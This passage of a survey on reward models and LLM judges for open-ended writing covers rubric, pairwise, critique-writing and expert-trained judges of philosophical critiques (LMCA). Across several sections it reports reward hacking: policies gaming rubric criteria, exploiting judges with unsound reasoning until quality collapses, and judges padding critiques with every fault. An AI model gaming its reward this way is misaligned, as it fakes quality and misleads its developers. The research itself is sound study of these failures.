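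The researchers improve the guide by testing edited versions on about 2,000 pairs of texts with human preferences, and they give the judge model no special training. They report that the system does better than earlier reward models on four benchmarks, with steady gains when it replaces a single-score reward model in policy training.

Comparing two texts partly solves the problem that a rubric's writer must already have found the flaw in an argument. A judge that listed the differences between the two critiques in the Aunt Dahlia case would probably notice that they blame different premises, and make that difference a criterion. It would still have to work out which critique is right. A criterion based on differences also can't catch a mistake that both texts share.

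Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train both the rubric writer and the judge. Their system, Rubric-ARM, uses two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses it to compare two responses. Both earn a reward when the judge picks the response marked as preferred in the training data. The researchers train the judge with the rubric writer fixed, then the rubric writer with the judge fixed, and repeat. Training both at once would be unstable, since each would be learning from a model that kept changing.

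Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on nine benchmarks for judges. An earlier system that trained the two parts separately averaged 70.1%, and the untrained Qwen model, prompted to do both jobs, averaged 58.9%. To train a policy, Xu and colleagues compare each response with the one the policy writes when it always takes the most probable next word. The judge reads each pair in both orders, so the reward is 0, ½ or 1. They report that training this way improved a 7-billion-parameter policy more than other reward models did.

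The rubric writer learns to write whatever criteria help the judge predict preferences. If the preferences in the data favour confident essays, a criterion about confidence will earn the rubric writer more reward than a criterion about whether the third premise is true. People can read the rubric, which makes such a bias easier to spot.

### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues, at Oxford and Microsoft Research, combine round robins with a changing rubric. Their judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. At first, it compares eight stories only on whether they fit the prompt. After every 100 steps, the software adds another criterion, such as plot, tension or originality, until there are 13. The newest criterion always carries half the weight.

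They chose to change the criterion after 100 steps, having first trained models on one criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Switching before the decline makes it harder for the policy to game any one criterion.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. They showed no significant preference for longer stories, and all three agreed on about 71% of the pairs. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the trained model's win rate kept rising past 1,000 training steps, while the win rate of a model trained on scores from a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred.

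The tests also separate the effect of comparing texts from the effect of adding criteria gradually. LechMazur, another writing benchmark, scores stories individually instead of comparing them.

| Reward | FictionBench win rate against the untrained model | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 77.0 |
| Scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 79.6 |
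| Comparisons, all criteria at once | 69.6% | 82.0 |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 80.9 |

On FictionBench, comparisons raised the win rate by 12 points with all the criteria at once and by 18 points with the gradual rubric. This is the best evidence for pairwise rewards among these systems, because the model and the criteria stayed the same. But the benefit was under two points on LechMazur. Comparisons may detect improvements that scores miss, or a policy trained on comparisons may do best on tests that resemble its training.

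The evidence for adding criteria gradually is weaker. When the researchers shuffled the order of the criteria, the FictionBench win rate ranged from 73.9% to 81.0%, so the four-point gain over using every criterion at once may be variation between runs. Adding criteria gradually did keep the writing more varied.

In medicine, by contrast, comparing answers added little. With criteria added gradually, training on scores raised the HealthBench result by 13.4%, and training on comparisons raised it by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can score a factual criterion, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, without another answer to compare it with. Comparison helps more with vaguer criteria, such as whether a plot is clear. "Is the inference sound?" is probably hard to score consistently too, but comparing two inferences doesn't help if the judge can't tell which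 one is sound.

### Do judges agree with readers?

A pairwise judge for stories should choose the ones that readers prefer. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LitBench* with stories from a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story had a clear lead in votes and was posted later, so that its lead didn't come from being available for longer. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

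The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers on 73% of the test pairs. Small open models without special training agreed on less than 60%. A trained Bradley–Terry reward model, which learns from pairs but scores each story alone, reached 78%, as did a reward model trained to read both stories and answer "A" or "B". Training the second model to write its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

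The Bradley–Terry model would need fewer calls as a reward, only one per text. But its scores can bunch together or drift upwards during training, which pairwise judging is meant to prevent.

In a follow-up study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the Bradley–Terry model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. The 46 crowd-workers who compared them preferred the story the model rated best 56.4% of the time. This is better than chance, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be among the easiest to tell apart. On five other benchmarks of writing preferences, mostly of edited drafts from language models, the Bradley–Terry model scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. A policy in training writes machine text, which may differ from Reddit stories in ways that affect the judge. Fein and colleagues also note that votes reflect humour,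 timing and an author's reputation.

### From stories to arguments

A reader's preference is fairly direct evidence that a story is good, because stories are partly meant to affect readers. In the pairs that Fein and colleagues read, the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke. But a reader may prefer one argument to another because they enjoyed it, agreed with its conclusion, or checked its steps. The preference alone doesn't show which of these happened, and only checking the steps measures the quality of the argument.

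Comparing two texts also can't remove a judge's bias towards one of them. A judge that overrates polished prose will still give the more polished essay an unfair advantage.

Two arguments that reply to the same position may still be easier to compare than to score separately. A judge that reads only the weaker critique in the Aunt Dahlia case may accept it, as Claude Opus 4 did. If the judge also reads the stronger critique, the rival explanation makes the flaw in the weaker one easier to see. Essays that defend opposite conclusions lack this benefit, and the judge is more likely to favor the one it already agrees with.

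Motwani and colleagues give a formula for how much a judge's choices can help. If a policy's texts typically differ in quality by some amount, then choosing the judge's favourite of two raises average quality by

typical difference in quality × (probability that the judge picks the better text − ½)

Suppose two essays typically differ in quality by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a judge picks the better one 75% of the time, using its choices raises average quality by 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 0.05, compared with choosing at random. A judge that is right only 40% of the time lowers it by 0.02. The exact calculation gives more weight to pairs with larger differences. For small training steps, the gain from reinforcement learning is proportional to this change in quality. Reward hacking can lower the judge's accuracy during training.

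For short fiction, the human comparisons suggest the number is positive. They don't show whether it is positive for philosophy, where a weak objection can look like a strong one, so a direct test on pairs of arguments would be more informative than any result on stories. The pairs could come from expert ratings of several critiques of the same position, like those in LMCA.

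## The case for judges that write a critique first

A pairwise judge may choose the better of two essays without showing why, so some developers make the judge describe a text's faults before it gives a verdict. Supporters argue that to name a fault in an essay on free will, a judge has to consider what the essay claims as well as how it reads. They add that a person can check whether the faults it names are real.

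An editing model can also use a critique to revise a text, and developers can reward the critique as a piece of writing. Rewarding critiques comes close to training a model in philosophy, where much of the work is objecting to other people's arguments.

### From helping readers to setting rewards

Early critique models were meant to help people. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models point out mistakes and omissions in summaries. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *FindTheFlaws* that readers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers without them.

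By 2024, researchers were also grading critiques and feeding them to reward models. *CriticEval* (2024) scores critiques from 1 to 10. GPT-4 Turbo rarely wrote one that scored 3 or less, while Llama-2-70B-Chat usually did. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) shows that weak critiques can make a reward model less accurate. Without critiques, a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better response for 55% of the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Its accuracy rose to 75% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo in its data and fell to 43% with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A 35-billion-parameter reward model gained two points even from the weak critiques.

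An ordinary reward model reads a response once and outputs a number, so any reasoning has to happen within that single pass. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the model write a critique first. A separate scoring component then read the prompt, the response and the critique, and produced the number. They trained it in three steps:

1. The model learned to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
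2. It wrote its own critiques of the training responses, and these replaced the larger model's.
3. The scoring component learned from them, using the Bradley–Terry model, to score the preferred response in each pair higher.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 for a 70-billion-parameter one. When the reward models picked the best of 16 responses, the win rate of their picks rose by only 1.84 and 0.89 points. Skipping the second step lowered the win rate by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than the whole gain, so the scoring component needs training on the kind of critique it will read. Llama 3.1 405B both chose the preferred responses for training and judged the win rates, so those figures partly measure agreement with one model.

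A *generative reward model* writes its score or verdict as part of its text, and software extracts it, so the model needs no separate scoring component. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version, in which the judge writes principles for the prompt, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. The training method, *self-principled critique tuning*, ends with reinforcement learning, in which the judge gets a reward of 1 if it gives its highest score to the response known to be best, and −1 otherwise. The 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.9 over four sets of benchmarks, and 67.5 without the principles.

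Such a judge writes different principles and critiques each time, so Liu and colleagues add up its scores over several readings. Eight readings raised the average from 67.9 to 70.6. Adding the scores also separates responses that would otherwise score about the same, since eight scores from 1 to 10 have 73 possible totals. A critique-out-loud model gained only 0.3 from the same treatment, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its score barely changing even when its critique changed a lot. This weakens the claim that people can inspect such a judge's reasons, because a critique that can change without changing the score probably didn't determine it.

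### Training a judge on its verdicts

Reinforcement learning has since become the usual way to train generative reward models. The judge receives two responses for which someone has recorded a preference and writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict. A critique earns 1 if its verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't. A program can check the match, so developers get a verifiable reward for judging texts that have no right answer, though the reward measures only agreement with whoever recorded the preference.

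The target can also be a rating. If a person gave an essay 5, a right-or-wrong reward treats a judge's scores of 4 and 1 as equally wrong. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the squared error, which is 1 for a score of 4 and 16 for a score of 1. The judge's score is the average of the digits it might write, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that is 60% likely to write 4 and 40% likely to write 5 gives 4.4. Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way raised its correlation with the known ratings by 8.4 points over a version trained only to imitate examples.

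*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter judge to write out a whole panel discussion. To create the training material, several strong models assessed pairs of answers, argued over their differences and reached a verdict. The researchers kept only the discussions whose verdict matched the human label, about 8,500 from some 20,000 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. The judge picked correctly on 74.5% of JudgeBench, a hard test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, compared with 65.8% for the best specialised judge with 70 billion parameters. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it still chose the same answer 83% of the time.

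The filter can discard a discussion that finds a real mistake, as one of their examples shows. The question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both answers say 16 hours, but one panellist notices that shirts dry side by side, so the correct answer is still 4 hours. The panel calls a tie, which matches the person's label. If the person had preferred the answer with the clearer working, the filter would have discarded the one discussion that found the mistake.

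### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

A judge that guesses between two texts is right half the time, whereas a wrong method rarely produces the right answer to a hard maths problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first, but says that both are factually correct and that the first is better structured. The human critic preferred it because the second contains historical errors. The paper counts a critique as flawed if it does not share its main points with a human's. By that measure, the critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a small specialised judge, though some of these critiques may have found a different, real fault.

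Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use the term *spurious correctness* for correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons, and connect it to reward hacking. They compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and the specialised RRM-32B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. On HelpSteer3, a set of response pairs with human preferences and written reasons, 40% of Qwen's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, against 59% of RRM's. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's measured quality kept improving under Qwen and collapsed under RRM. If a judge prefers a comforting reply because it has bullet points, the policy will learn to write bullet points. Because the study compared only two judges, some other difference between them could have caused the collapse.

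Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse, because a right verdict earns the same reward whether or not the critique is sound. Of every 100 verdicts that Qwen3-14B gave on HelpSteer3, about 74 were right, and about 30 of those 74 had unsound reasons. Lai and colleagues trained one version of the model further with a reward for right verdicts, and another with a reward only when the verdict was right and the reasons matched a reference.

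| Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons together | 76.3% | 29.2% |

With an 8-billion-parameter model, training on verdicts barely changed the share. Policies also improved more when trained with judges that were rewarded for their reasons.

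These rates depend on the reference reasons, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote. It also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. In two of the three benchmarks, the data recorded only a preference, so Gemini wrote reasons to fit it. When Gemini 3 Pro was a judge on those two, under 2% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious, the lowest rate of any model, perhaps because its critiques resemble the references it wrote. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's matching against human annotators, but that doesn't show that the reference reasons were the ones people had for their preferences.

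They also report that models write sounder critiques when they reason at length before answering. On HelpSteer3, the rate of unsound critiques fell from 20.5% to 11.7% with GPT-5's reasoning mode, but rose from 24.9% to 29.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2's. Other researchers have compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges more directly by training policies against both.

### Rewarding the critique itself

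To reward a critique, developers need a way to tell a good one from a bad one. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested whether models could judge them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models instead measured how far a critique's main points overlapped with a human's, accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small, but these models were much better at comparing a critique with an expert's than at judging it on their own.

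The judge earned an extra reward for overlap between its critique and a human's, but only if its verdict was also correct. Wang and colleagues' measure of overlap counts both the human's points that the judge missed and the judge's points that the human didn't make. Rewarding only coverage of the human's points tended to cause reward hacking, since a judge could then list every fault it could think of.

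Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, score a critique point by point. A model turns a human critique into a list of key points, and a checker labels each one as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. The score is

2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

Suppose the list for an essay on free will has four points, and the judge's critique gets two right, omits one and misstates one. The critique scores 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. If it had omitted the misstated point, it would score 0.67, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. But the formula counts only points on the list, so the judge could add three invented faults and the critique would still score 0.57.

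Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs came with human critiques. A model trained on those critiques wrote the key points for the rest. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 69.2%, compared with 65.9% for training on verdicts alone. On LitBench, the test of Reddit stories, it reached 65.7%, well below the 78% of the Bradley–Terry reward model, which writes no critique. A 12-billion-parameter judge did a little better, but its critiques shared few points with human ones. Agreement was 19 out of 100, compared with 15 without the reward for critiques.

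Judges that write better critiques seem to provide better rewards, though some of the evidence is modest. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, a policy won 15.2% of comparisons before training, 19.2% after training with a verdict-only judge and 21.4% after training with Li and colleagues' judge. Wang and colleagues used four judge models to compare two policies on all of Arena-Hard. The policy trained with their critique-rewarded judge won 52% of comparisons and the one trained with a verdict-only judge won 39%, with the rest ties. The winning policy also wrote shorter answers.

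### Critiques as feedback for revision

A critique is also useful if it helps someone improve the text, so researchers can test critiques by using them to revise it. Wang and colleagues gave their judge's critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to change only what the critiques called for. The revised answers solved 87.2% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a judge trained on verdicts. On a mathematics test the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. On Arena-Hard, where another model decides whether a revision is better, the win rates were 7.0% and 6.6%. Testing critiques this way doesn't solve the problem of judging a philosophical essay, because someone still has to judge the revised essay.

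Li and colleagues have the judge revise critiques during its own training. When every critique in a group reaches the wrong verdict, GRPO provides no training signal. The software then tells the judge which key points one of its critiques missed or misstated and asks it to try again, without revealing which text people preferred. When this step was left out, a 12-billion-parameter judge's scores fell by about four points on one benchmark and by about one point or less on the others.

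### Testing critiques against known faults

When experts already know what is wrong with a text, researchers can check whether a critique finds it. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws for this purpose, with questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language based on logic. Each question comes with long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific errors they contain. Models made some of these errors on their own and inserted others when instructed to. People then reviewed the inserted errors and sometimes rewrote them.

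When a test includes both flawed and sound solutions, researchers can count how often a critic names the real error and how often it objects to a sound solution. A critic that rejects a wrong dose because the explanation is too brief gets the verdict right but misses the error. Recchia and colleagues worry that such a critic relies on shortcuts that will fail on harder problems. On some of the tasks, human experts outperformed the best models of early 2025. The same idea has worked in training. In a 2023 study of competition mathematics, a model trained on feedback about each step solved 78% of the test problems, substantially more than one trained on final answers.

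Researchers could build a limited version of this for philosophy. They could take a valid argument, change the meaning of "free" halfway through, and see whether a critic notices. The Aunt Dahlia argument would also fit, since the raters agreed on which premise was at fault. But FindTheFlaws focuses on errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong, and a philosophical essay has no final answer that would reveal an error. Planted errors would mostly test whether a critic recognises familiar fallacies.

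The sound solutions are harder to replace. Experts can certify that a proof is correct, but few philosophers would certify that an essay on free will has no faults. Without essays known to be free of faults, nobody can say when a critic has raised a false alarm. An objection missing from the experts' list might be a mistake or the best objection anyone has made. Wang and colleagues' measure would penalise that objection, and Li and colleagues' would not count it.

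Both methods also reward a critique only if its verdict matches the recorded preference. Suppose the person who recorded it believes in free will and preferred the essay that defends it. A judge that finds the flaw in that essay and prefers the other one gets no reward, so training on such preferences would teach the judge not to criticize certain arguments. Experts who rate each objection separately, as in LMCA, don't have to choose a winning essay or list its faults in advance.

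## The case for judges trained on expert ratings of arguments

An expert can see that an objection to an essay fails without deciding whether the essay's conclusion is true. Some researchers think developers can therefore train a judge for unsettled questions. Experts rate objections, the judge learns to predict their ratings, and it then rates objections that no expert has seen. Researchers built such a judge in 2026 but have not yet used it to train a policy, so the case for the method depends on how well the judge agrees with experts.

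### Why rate arguments and not conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built the LMCA dataset on their claim that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. They add that rating one aspect of an argument at a time sometimes helps.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob has two objections. The first is that consequences are not all that matters, which he supports with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which people's reactions seem to depend on more than how many die. The second is the problem of infinite welfare. The trolley objection is more central to the theory, but it depends on intuitions that Alice may not share. The infinity objection is easy to defend, but it weakens the theory less. Alice and Bob could agree on all of this and still disagree about utilitarianism, and a single mark for each objection would not show that.

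Ratings of arguments are useful only if they help someone reach a conclusion. Cooper and colleagues think they do, because people usually reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and weighing arguments. But they acknowledge that philosophers have settled few big debates.

Older datasets of rated arguments measured something closer to persuasiveness. Crowd-workers gave a single score to each one- or two-sentence argument in several datasets IBM built for its debating system. Other studies measured how much an argument changed non-experts' views. Cooper and colleagues wanted longer arguments and raters with experience in the field, partly because they hope to make models better at research on AI risk, where experiments often can't settle a question. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) opposes that aim, arguing that current models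 are safe largely because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

### What LMCA contains

Each entry in LMCA has a *position text* that argues for a claim, a critique of that text, and one or more people's ratings of the critique. The 2025 version had 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the current size as 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty).

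Most positions in the 2025 version came from human writing. The researchers adapted 168 from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and took 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote most of the text of another 68.

Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. The researchers generated many, had their best model judges rate them all, and kept some that the judges disagreed on and some that they rated highly, including ones that did not deserve it. They made the final selection by hand. This makes the dataset a harder test for model judges than a random sample would be.

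Rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average. The raters don't see where a critique came from, though Cooper and colleagues admit it is often obvious when a model wrote one. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a judge trained on LMCA mostly learns one researcher's judgement. When several people rated the same critique, their ratings were closer to each other than to the models' ratings.

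### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven numbers from 0 to 1:

- *Centrality* is how much the position would suffer if the claims that the critique disputes were false.
- *Strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness* is the share of the critique's own statements that are true.
- *Clarity* is how precisely a reader can work out, with some effort, what the critique means.
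- *Dead weight* is the share of the text that adds nothing to the argument.
- *Single issue* is whether the critique keeps to one point.
- *Overall* is how good the critique is, all things considered.

Centrality and strength can be interpreted in terms of probability. Suppose a position is that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that Z follows from either of them, so Z is 75% likely. If X is false, Z's probability drops by a third, to 50%, so a critique that disputes X has a centrality of about one third. If the critique only makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives one sixth, which matches the relative drop in Z's probability from 75% to 62.5%.

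When they compare raters or score a judge, Cooper and colleagues use only this product of centrality and strength, because people who reach the same verdict often divide it differently between the two. One position text praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters can be honest without thinking strategically. A critique describes a voter who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote is for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone.

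Four people rated this critique. A rater could decide that it succeeds completely against one of the position's several claims, and so rate it low on centrality and high on strength. Another could treat it as a weaker attack on the case for approval voting in general.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
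| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden differ by 0.27 on strength and 0.16 on centrality, but the products of their two scores are almost equal and their overall ratings are the same.

Raters start the overall rating from the product, then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a complete refutation might earn only 0.5 if the text is unclear and full of mistakes. The overall rating therefore depends partly on style but mostly on the argument.

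Several rules keep the ratings focused on the argument rather than its conclusion. A critique of mind–body dualism gets a strength of 0 if its only point is that most philosophers reject dualism. A critique gets a low score if it merely disagrees, for instance by replying that 10% is a lot to someone who called it a little, or if it only makes a point that anyone who held the position would already know, such as that a policy might have some downside. Raters are supposed to give a good objection full credit even if they had already thought of it. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, it gets a very low score. Other rules, about how confidently a critique states its points and how many it makes, would matter a great deal once a model in training could exploit them.

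The rules can't keep conclusions entirely out of the ratings. Some positions openly rest on a disputed view, such as that God exists, and if a critique just denies that view, the rater has to take a side. Raters also give higher scores to critiques that appeal to an imagined case when they share the intuition behind it. Cooper and colleagues found that such disagreements mattered much less than differences over what a text meant, though they note that other raters might have had a different experience.

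### Measuring a judge's errors

The researchers score a judge by comparing its ratings with a person's. They use two measures, and the Aunt Dahlia argument shows how the measures differ. The table compares Claude Opus 4's and Emery Cooper's ratings of the critique that faults the premise about her beliefs. It uses the paper's *custom weighted loss*, a weighted average of the gaps between the two sets of ratings.

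| Rating | Emery Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Loss | | | | | 0.73 |

The loss of 0.73 is about three times Opus 4's average of 0.242. The model and the expert both rated the critique as clear, concise and aimed at the heart of the position, and differed only on whether it works. Cooper and colleagues describe the mistake as fairly typical, in that the model reached its verdict with little reasoning. Giving models rated examples in the prompt made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes of this kind.

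If a person rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the formula uses only the clarity and overall ratings, weighted equally, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't say much about its strength.

The other measure, the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, checks only whether the judge puts critiques of the same position in the right order. For each pair, the judge's error is

- 0 if it ranks the two critiques in the same order as the expert
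- the gap between the expert's overall ratings if it ranks them the other way round
- half that gap if it gives them equal scores

The software averages the errors over all pairs for a position, then over positions. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert's preference may be little more than noise. Reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques gives an error of 1.00, since Emery Cooper rated them 0 and 1. But a judge that gave the bad critique 0.90 and the good one 0.95 would have no error on that pair.

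This leniency matters less for reinforcement learning than it seems to, because GRPO cancels out any error that is the same for the whole group. Squared error, a more common measure, would heavily penalise a judge that overrated every critique by the same amount. It also favours cautious ratings. Suppose experts rated every critique either 0 or 1 and a judge was right 80% of the time. Its average squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, and about 0.16 if it answered 0.17 or 0.83, even though it would be no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. When Cooper and colleagues tried squared error on the overall rating, only a few of the best models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a bit over 0.3.

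In 2025, the best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning mode made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. However, the prompt already asked every model to think step by step. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train the reasoning mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

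### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes LMCA researchers' attempt to teach a smaller model to rate critiques as the experts do. Judges usually write out their reasoning before rating an LMCA critique, and researchers average several attempts because the ratings vary. This process is expensive. Judges that reason this way are also hard to train, because the ideal training material would be experts' full written reasoning, and LMCA has mostly numerical ratings with few comments.

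The researchers therefore asked the judge for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each. If the model puts 70% on 8 and 30% on 9, the rating is 8.3. The judge needs only one pass over each text, and the same text always gets the same rating. This removes random differences between readings, which GRPO can magnify. But a policy can also more easily exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

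A judge that gives no reasons might rate less accurately than one that reasons in writing first. On a small test, the ranking error of the untrained model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rose from 0.100 with written reasoning to 0.108 when it gave only a single digit. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065. (Opus's probabilities are not available, so for the test without reasoning the researchers averaged eight quick ratings from 0 to 99.) Dropping written reasoning also leaves people with no reasons to inspect, which supporters of critique-writing judges consider a major benefit of such judges.

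Training adjusted only a small add-on to the model, not its original weights. For each critique, the target was a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating, so that small errors were penalised much less than large ones. If the target had been only the correct average, a judge could have met it for a critique rated 0.5 by splitting its probability between the lowest and highest digits.

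The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split. All five judges ranked the test critiques better than the untrained model. On average, training closed about half the gap between Qwen 3.6-27B and Opus 4.8, and the trained judges often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of writing out their reasoning, and the researchers averaged three attempts.

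Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert considered worthless. One test set had 100 critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or below.

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Untrained judge's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

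This is the most useful thing the judge could have learned for use as a reward. The policy being trained is itself a language model, and if its worthless objections can score 0.9, training will do little to improve them.

Each judge went through its training set three times, which was not enough. When the researchers trained one for twelve passes, its error on the test critiques fell much further, even though it trained on 262 critiques instead of 343.

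| Judge for one division of the data | Error on English critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

An error of 0.053 is close to the 0.050 that Opus 4.8 scored with written reasoning on the small test, though the two figures may not cover the same critiques and the longer run used only one of the five divisions. Even so, the 262 ratings would take one expert only 22 to 66 hours, at 5 to 15 minutes each. By comparison, Fein and colleagues had nearly 44,000 pairs of stories for the LitBench reward model.

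### Whether the judge reads the argument

A judge could rank many pairs in LMCA correctly by guessing who wrote each critique, without following any argument. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and that the long ones they wrote themselves, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong. A judge that marks down everything a model writes would also give no worthless model-written critique a high rating.

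To test for this, the researchers reworded the critiques. The trained judges still outperformed the untrained model on the reworded versions, and each critique's rating stayed very close to its original rating. So the judges had not simply memorised the experts' phrasing.

The untrained model's ratings barely changed with the rewriting either. This is evidence against the explanation that it overrated worthless critiques because it mistook fluent, confident prose for a good argument, since new wording should then have changed its ratings. The researchers also suggest that the filtering may explain some of the overrating, since they had used model judges to choose which model-written critiques went into LMCA. The critique of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs suggests another possibility. It makes a familiar philosophical move in the wrong place, and a judge that responds to familiar moves would rate it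 just as highly however it was worded.

Translation into Mandarin changes a text more than paraphrase does, and the results on translated critiques were mixed. On two of the five divisions, the trained judge ranked them less well than the untrained model did. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early. The twelve-pass judge did improve in Mandarin, but on a division where three passes had already helped, so this doesn't show that more training would fix the two divisions that got worse.

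Paraphrase and translation roughly preserve a critique's length, the number of points it makes, and the kind of objection it raises. The researchers say that the judge could be using superficial cues that survive rewriting. A stricter test would compare only critiques of the same position written by the same model. In reinforcement learning, every text in a group comes from the same policy, so a judge that can only tell human writing from model writing could not usefully rank those texts.

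The researchers call training a policy against the judge a natural next step. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge and think there are probably many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Developers could also skip the special training and use the strongest general-purpose model as the judge. The Conceptual Reasoning Index shows how good the candidates are. Cooper and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and at Anthropic, combine three tests:

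- LMCA has 60% of the weight.
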